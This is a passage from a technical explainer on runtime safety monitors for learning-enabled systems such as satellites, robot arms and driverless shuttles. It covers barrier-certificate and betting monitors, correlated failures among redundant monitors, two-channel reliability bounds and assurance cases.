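The researchers tested the monitor in a simulation of one satellite approaching another. For one eight-layer certificate, a verifier that checked the whole state space had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average for all the certificates, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

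Looking further ahead also produced more alarms. For a 16-layer certificate that the full verifier had already shown to be wrong, the monitor flagged 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. An alarm means that the satellite could reach a state that violates the certificate, though it might never have entered that state. The method does not require a proof for every state, but it still depends on an accurate model of the satellite's motion to calculate which states the satellite can reach.

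### Betting against the certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the proof with a statistical test, which removes the need for a motion model. Its certificate $B$ runs in the opposite direction, with a value of at least 1 in every unsafe state, and this value must not rise on average from one step to the next. If both conditions hold, a vehicle that starts at $B = 0.04$ stays safe with at least 96 percent probability.

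The monitor works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets at each step that $B$ will rise. The stake changes according to

$$S_{t+1} = S_t\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(B_{t+1} - B_t)\big),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier movements of $B$. If the certificate is valid, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm at a stake of 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent per run, however often the monitor checks.

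This guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. The bet can be at most $1/B_t$, because a larger one could make the stake negative. If $B$ rises steadily, the stake can grow by at most the same factor as $B$. A vehicle that starts at $B = 0.04$ then cannot trigger the alarm before $B$ reaches 0.8, close to the level of an unsafe state.

Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a large pre-trained model. They introduced six faults, such as rotated movement commands or a constant force on the hand, and stopped the arm at each alarm. This reduced the number of runs in which the arm left its permitted workspace from 83 of 180 (46 percent) to 19 (11 percent). In most of the remaining failures, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence.

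They achieved this result by using a lower alarm threshold early in the run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 percent. With a constant threshold that kept the 10 percent limit, 22 percent of the runs were unsafe. The lower threshold caused no false alarms in this test's fault-free runs.

### An assumption that nobody wrote down

A composed confidence covers only the listed assumptions. If the car's braking proof also depends on the tyres being intact, but nobody has listed that assumption, the confidence stays at 0.846 even when a tyre is flat.

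General checks on the vehicle's behaviour can help detect faults that no one listed. The assumptions for the underwater robot did not mention the fins separately, but a stuck fin changes how the robot turns, so its motion no longer fits the equations. The model monitor could therefore detect a stuck fin, though not very reliably. Its AUC for distinguishing cases that fitted the equations from those that didn't was only 0.68.

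The betting monitor can also detect unlisted causes. When Cao and colleagues added a disturbance to a simulated system partway through each run, the alarm rate rose above the 5 percent limit for 82 percent of the starting states. The alarms were correct that the assumption had failed, which invalidated the certificate, but they were unnecessary for safety because none of these runs became unsafe.

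The taxiing monitor is more vulnerable because it tracks the aircraft only through the steering commands, and its model leaves out wind. If a gust pushes the aircraft into the right strip, the monitor still places it in the centre. If the network then makes an error that leads to a right turn, the monitor accepts the estimate, since an aircraft in the centre would have room for the turn. The real aircraft leaves the taxiway without an alarm. Comparing the tracked position with the camera's estimates over several steps might reveal the gust, but a designer would have to anticipate the need for that check.

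A missing safety requirement is even harder to detect. The proof covers only the edges of the taxiway and the aircraft's heading, so a baggage truck parked on the centre line violates none of its assumptions. The aircraft can follow the line perfectly and hit the truck. A data-based monitor that flags unfamiliar images might detect the truck because it does not depend on the proof's assumptions, but detection is not guaranteed.

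### An assumption that no sensor can observe

Some hidden conditions can be inferred from other measurements. No sensor on the mountain car measured the errors in its position and speed readings, but those errors affected how the readings changed over time. The state monitor inferred the errors well enough to predict whether its assumption held, with an AUC of 0.99 and an expected calibration error of 0.02. This worked because the simulated car largely followed the equations that the monitor used.

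Other conditions cannot be detected until it is too late. A car driving at a steady speed gets little information about how well its tyres will grip when it brakes hard. Suppose that the road has enough grip on 98 percent of trips and no measurement distinguishes the other 2 percent. A monitor that always outputs 0.98 is then perfectly calibrated, and its expected and conservative calibration errors are both zero. But it gives the same confidence on ice as on a dry road, so it can never warn the driver. For this reason, Ruchkin and colleagues recommend checking both a monitor's calibration and how well it separates good cases from bad ones.

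Engineers can sometimes make such a condition observable, for example by adding a sensor or braking briefly to test the grip. Otherwise, they can remove the assumption by proving safety for the worst value they consider possible. The braking rule would then always use the wet-road distance, or a longer one if the road might be icy. The car would brake earlier than necessary on most trips, but its safety would no longer depend on a condition that no monitor can check.

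## How much confidence a combination of monitors earns

A vehicle with both a learned monitor and a verified rule has two chances to catch each dangerous error. The probability that both miss an error is the product of their miss rates only if they miss errors independently, and monitors that watch the same component may well miss the same errors.

### Two monitors on one component

Suppose one monitor misses 30 percent of a component's errors and rejects 10 percent of its correct outputs, while another misses 20 percent and rejects 5 percent. If an alarm from either one is enough to reject an output, an error gets through only when both miss it. If the misses are independent, that happens to 6 percent of errors (0.3 × 0.2). But if the weaker monitor misses every error that the better one misses, 20 percent get through and the weaker monitor adds no safety. It still adds false alarms, and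 the two monitors together reject 15 percent of correct outputs if they never reject the same one.

The system could instead reject an output only when both monitors flag it. This reduces false alarms, but an error then gets through if either monitor misses it.

| | Either monitor can raise the alarm | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, if independent | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Possible range | 0 to 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
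| False-alarm rate, if independent | 0.145 | 0.005 |
| Possible range | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.05 |

If the component makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs and the monitors are independent, letting either monitor raise the alarm catches about 38 more errors than requiring both to do so, but it also causes nearly 1,400 more false alarms. An engineer should compare the pair with the better monitor used alone at a stricter threshold, since that would also catch more errors and raise more false alarms.

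Misses coincide mainly because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose that 20 percent of the errors occur in glare. The weaker monitor misses 90 percent of these and 15 percent of the rest, and the better one misses 80 percent and 5 percent. Their overall miss rates are still 30 and 20 percent. Even if they are independent within each group, the joint miss rate is

$$0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.15 \times 0.05 = 0.15,$$

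two and a half times the simple product. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula, which comes from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the overall failure rates, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the failure rates on cases of a given difficulty. The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both monitors, as in the glare example, where it is 0.09. It is negative when each monitor is strong where the other is weak, and the pair then does better than it would if their failures were independent. Negative covariance is the best reason to combine different kinds of monitor, but engineers have to measure the covariance to know whether they have achieved it.

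### Programs and networks that fail together

The classic test of independence used ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program, from the same specification, that used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

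The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 expected if their failures were independent. For some pairs, the excess was far larger. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 of the million cases, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same case, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 cases where the Virginia program failed.

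Some of these failures came from the same misunderstanding. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from a single small problem, and they did not conclude that redundancy is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) applied their statistical test to 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again rejected independence, although 27 of the programs never failed. Redundancy still helped, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which reports that a majority vote among three agent-written programs reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites,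 mixing programs from different models achieved less than half the improvement that independence would predict. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) calls the fraction of the predicted improvement that is achieved "redundancy effectiveness".

Neural networks show the same pattern. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) describes an attempt to train image classifiers to fail on different inputs. Reducing the correlation between two networks' failures to about 0.5 raised their joint accuracy from 93.5 percent by almost one point. A correlation of 0.5 is still a long way from independence. If two networks each err on a share $p$ of inputs and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both err on a share

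$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this is about 0.5 percent, or 50 times what independence would give.

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found substantial error correlations, particularly between models that shared algorithms, training data or an underlying foundation model. Shared errors especially weaken monitors that look for disagreement between models. On one dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so this kind of monitor may become less useful as models improve.

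All these measurements concern whole programs or models, and there is little direct evidence on pairs of monitors. The runway study allows one rough test of independence. Its cone and final-layer checks together missed errors on 12.7 percent of images, close to the 12.5 percent expected if the two were independent. However, the cone check caught few more errors than random rejection would have, and random rejection is independent of any other check. The result is therefore weak evidence about two monitors that are both good at finding errors.

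### A reliable channel and a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Their idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of software, too many to claim that it had no faults, so engineers had to show that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) was at most 0.001. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler.

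Channel A is the complex system, and channel B is the simple one. A fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability $p_A$. B is perfect if it would never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it ran, and $p_B$ is the probability that B is not perfect.

The whole system fails on a demand only if A fails and B also fails, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail when A does, so Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it always would. This gives

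$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}).$$

B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, not something that happens on some demands and not on others. Once $p_A$ is known, learning that B has a flaw somewhere does not change the chance that A fails on this particular demand. The two events are therefore independent, and

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

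If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the limit is 0.001 × 0.01, or one failure in 100,000 demands. Two ordinary channels with probabilities of failure on demand of 0.001 and 0.01 give the same result when multiplied, but if their failures coincide, both could fail together on one demand in 1,000.

Dependence can return through the assessors' uncertainty about the two numbers. Suppose they think the developers either understood the requirements well, with $p_A = 0.0002$ and $p_B = 0.002$, or badly, with $p_A = 0.0018$ and $p_B = 0.018$. If both are equally likely, the averages are 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability $C$ for faults that would defeat both channels:

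$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' estimates assuming there is no such shared fault. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for $C$, which is also the limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for claims about common-cause faults. The example then comes to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay near 10⁻⁵ because of the shared faults.

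Littlewood and Povyakalo offer another method, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 percent confident that $p_A$ is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 percent confident that $p_B$ is too, can be at least 85 percent confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the argument to a "quasi-perfect" second channel. However, assessors' beliefs about the two channels can still be dependent.

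### Which monitors can claim perfection

A short braking rule is a good candidate for channel B because engineers can specify it in a few lines, prove that the code meets the specification and test the result. A single test failure would disprove the claim that the code is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for software with this kind of evidence, though they admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

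Engineers can rarely make the same claim about a learned monitor, because they usually know of errors it misses. Its probability of imperfection is then 1, and the formula gives no improvement over channel A alone. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that a possibly perfect machine-learning model exists for any real-world task, because failures are too easy to find.

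Learned monitors can still make channel A more reliable. Engineers can treat the network and its learned monitor together as channel A and measure how often the network produces a dangerous output that the monitor misses. The learned monitor's misses need not be independent of the network's errors, because this measurement includes any tendency of the two to fail together. The verified monitor then serves as channel B.

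The formula changes slightly for a monitor that watches a component in continuous use. Littlewood and Rushby limit the rate of undetected failures to

$$M + F_A P_B,$$

where $F_A$ is the component's failure rate, $P_B$ the monitor's probability of imperfection and $M$ the rate of failures caused by parts they share. If the component fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and $P_B$ is 0.01, the second term is 10⁻⁵ per hour. But if both rely on a camera whose faults mislead them once in 10,000 hours, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and proving the monitor more thoroughly would hardly reduce it.

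A proof also shows only that a monitor meets its specification. In 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines Airbus A300 registered roll rates above 40 degrees per second, which its designers had considered physically implausible. It classified this as a fault in the aircraft's data system and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The roll rates were real, and although the monitor worked as specified, the specified condition was a poor sign of the fault it was meant to detect.

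Littlewood and Rushby treat the match between a monitored condition and the real danger as a question of reliability, because the match can be good on one occasion and bad on the next. They recommend deriving the monitored conditions from the safety argument for the whole system. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had a separate low-fuel monitor, but the warning computer did not use its output unless both main fuel computers had failed. A monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier.

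The A300 incident also shows that we may need strong assurance against a monitor's false alarms. When an unnecessary alarm is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to false alarms may need to be as low as 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻³ if tests also show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one.

### Statistical guarantees for a monitored network

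Bensalem and colleagues do not rely on perfection. They propose a statistical guarantee for a network and its learned monitor together, of the form

$$P(\text{error rate} \le \epsilon) > 1 - \delta.$$

For example, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$ would mean at least 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no higher than one in 1,000.

The box monitor uses positive boxes for activations recorded when the network's decisions were right, and negative boxes for those recorded when they were wrong. It accepts a decision if the activations fall in a positive box and rejects it if they fall in a negative one. The guarantee does not cover inputs whose activations fall in neither.

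The calculation has two levels. The first puts an upper limit on the network's error rate within each box. If engineers collect 1,000 fresh examples in a positive box and the network is right on all of them, they can be 95 percent confident that its error rate there is below 0.3 percent. Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that Bensalem and colleagues suggest for this step, gives a looser limit of 3.9 percent. The second level estimates how often future inputs will fall in boxes that the monitor can classify with confidence.

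Bensalem and colleagues leave the combination of the two levels to future work. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of inputs fall in positive boxes with an error rate of at most 0.3 percent, and the vehicle rejects everything else. At most 0.27 percent of all inputs then lead to an accepted error. But this figure assumes that the limit for every box is correct. With 200 boxes and 95 percent confidence in each, about ten limits could be wrong. To be 95 percent confident in all of them at once, engineers would have to raise the limit for each box from 0.3 to about 0.8 percent, or collect nearly three times as many examples.

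Such a guarantee is weaker than a proof that no failure will occur, which Bensalem and colleagues consider infeasible in an uncertain environment. The guarantee applies only while inputs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Bensalem and colleagues recommend a single figure for the whole perception component only when its failures are unrelated to those of other components. If failures may coincide, the analysis should use a separate guarantee for each input.

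### What calibration can and cannot establish

A system that combines learned and verified monitors has both proven and measured parts. Suppose a vehicle must brake when a network's uncertainty exceeds 0.7. Engineers can prove that the program applies this rule correctly and that braking is safe, but they set the 0.7 threshold using tests.

In their research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) state that calibration "does not turn empirical thresholds into formal guarantees". This applies even to conformal calibration, which rests on a theorem, because the theorem assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the recorded ones, and calibration cannot prove that assumption.

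Zheng and colleagues also warn against combining proofs, test statistics, simulations and field observations into a single confidence score. A proof may hold for every state in a model that omits pedestrians, while a field test may include only a few hundred pedestrians. Averaging the two would hide both weaknesses. A calculated failure probability is still useful if readers can see every term and the evidence behind it.

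### An assurance case for a combination

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a safety claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. For example, a hypothetical driverless shuttle on a factory site has two systems that can each stop it when an obstacle appears. One is a camera network with a learned monitor, and the other is a verified braking program with its own laser scanner. The safety claim is that the shuttle fails to stop in time on at most 3 in 100,000 encounters with an obstacle.

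| Claim | Evidence | Figure | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera network and its learned monitor, tested together, rarely fail to stop the shuttle | 3,000 independent encounters without a failure | at most 10⁻³, with 95% confidence | retraining, a new site, different weather |
| The braking program meets its specification | machine-checked proof, review, tests without failure | 10⁻² chance of imperfection, by assessors' judgement | a change to the code, or one failure |
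| The scanner detects obstacles that the camera system misses (weakest link) | 300 staged obstacles that the camera system missed, all detected | at most 10⁻² missed, with 95% confidence if the staged obstacles are representative | shiny, low or overhanging objects that the trial left out |
| Shared parts work and the brakes are as strong as the proof assumes | brake tests on wet ground, analysis of shared parts | at most 10⁻⁵, by assessors' judgement | worn brakes, ice |
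| The shuttle is safe once it has stopped | study of the site and its traffic | no figure | a stop on a rail crossing |

When the camera system fails, the backup can fail because the program is imperfect or because the scanner misses the obstacle. Adding the shared causes gives

$$10^{-5} + 10^{-3}\,(10^{-2} + 10^{-2}) = 3 \times 10^{-5}.$$

There is 5 percent doubt about each of two of these figures, so this method gives at most about 90 percent confidence in the total, even if the assessors' judgements are right.

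The scanner claim is the weakest because its evidence comes from staged obstacles. The camera system fails on at most one encounter in 1,000, so collecting 300 real failures would take at least 300,000 encounters. If the scanner misses 20 percent of the obstacles that the camera system misses, the total rises to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, seven times the claimed figure. The scanner's miss rate on obstacles in general cannot replace data on the camera system's failures, because a scanner that misses only one obstacle in 200 overall could still miss every obstacle that the camera system misses.

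The table covers only failures to stop. A full case would also need similar claims about unnecessary stops, since either system can cause one and a sudden stop can injure a passenger.

Zheng and colleagues propose updating assurance cases throughout a system's life. Each time the scanner alone stops the shuttle for a real obstacle, the log gains a natural example of the kind needed to support the weakest claim. These records still make the combination look safer than it is, because an obstacle that both systems miss shows up only as a collision or a near miss. Retraining the camera network would also make the old records unreliable, since the new version may miss different obstacles. Engineers would have to repeat the camera tests and the scanner trial, but the proof of the braking program would still hold because it does not depend on the network.
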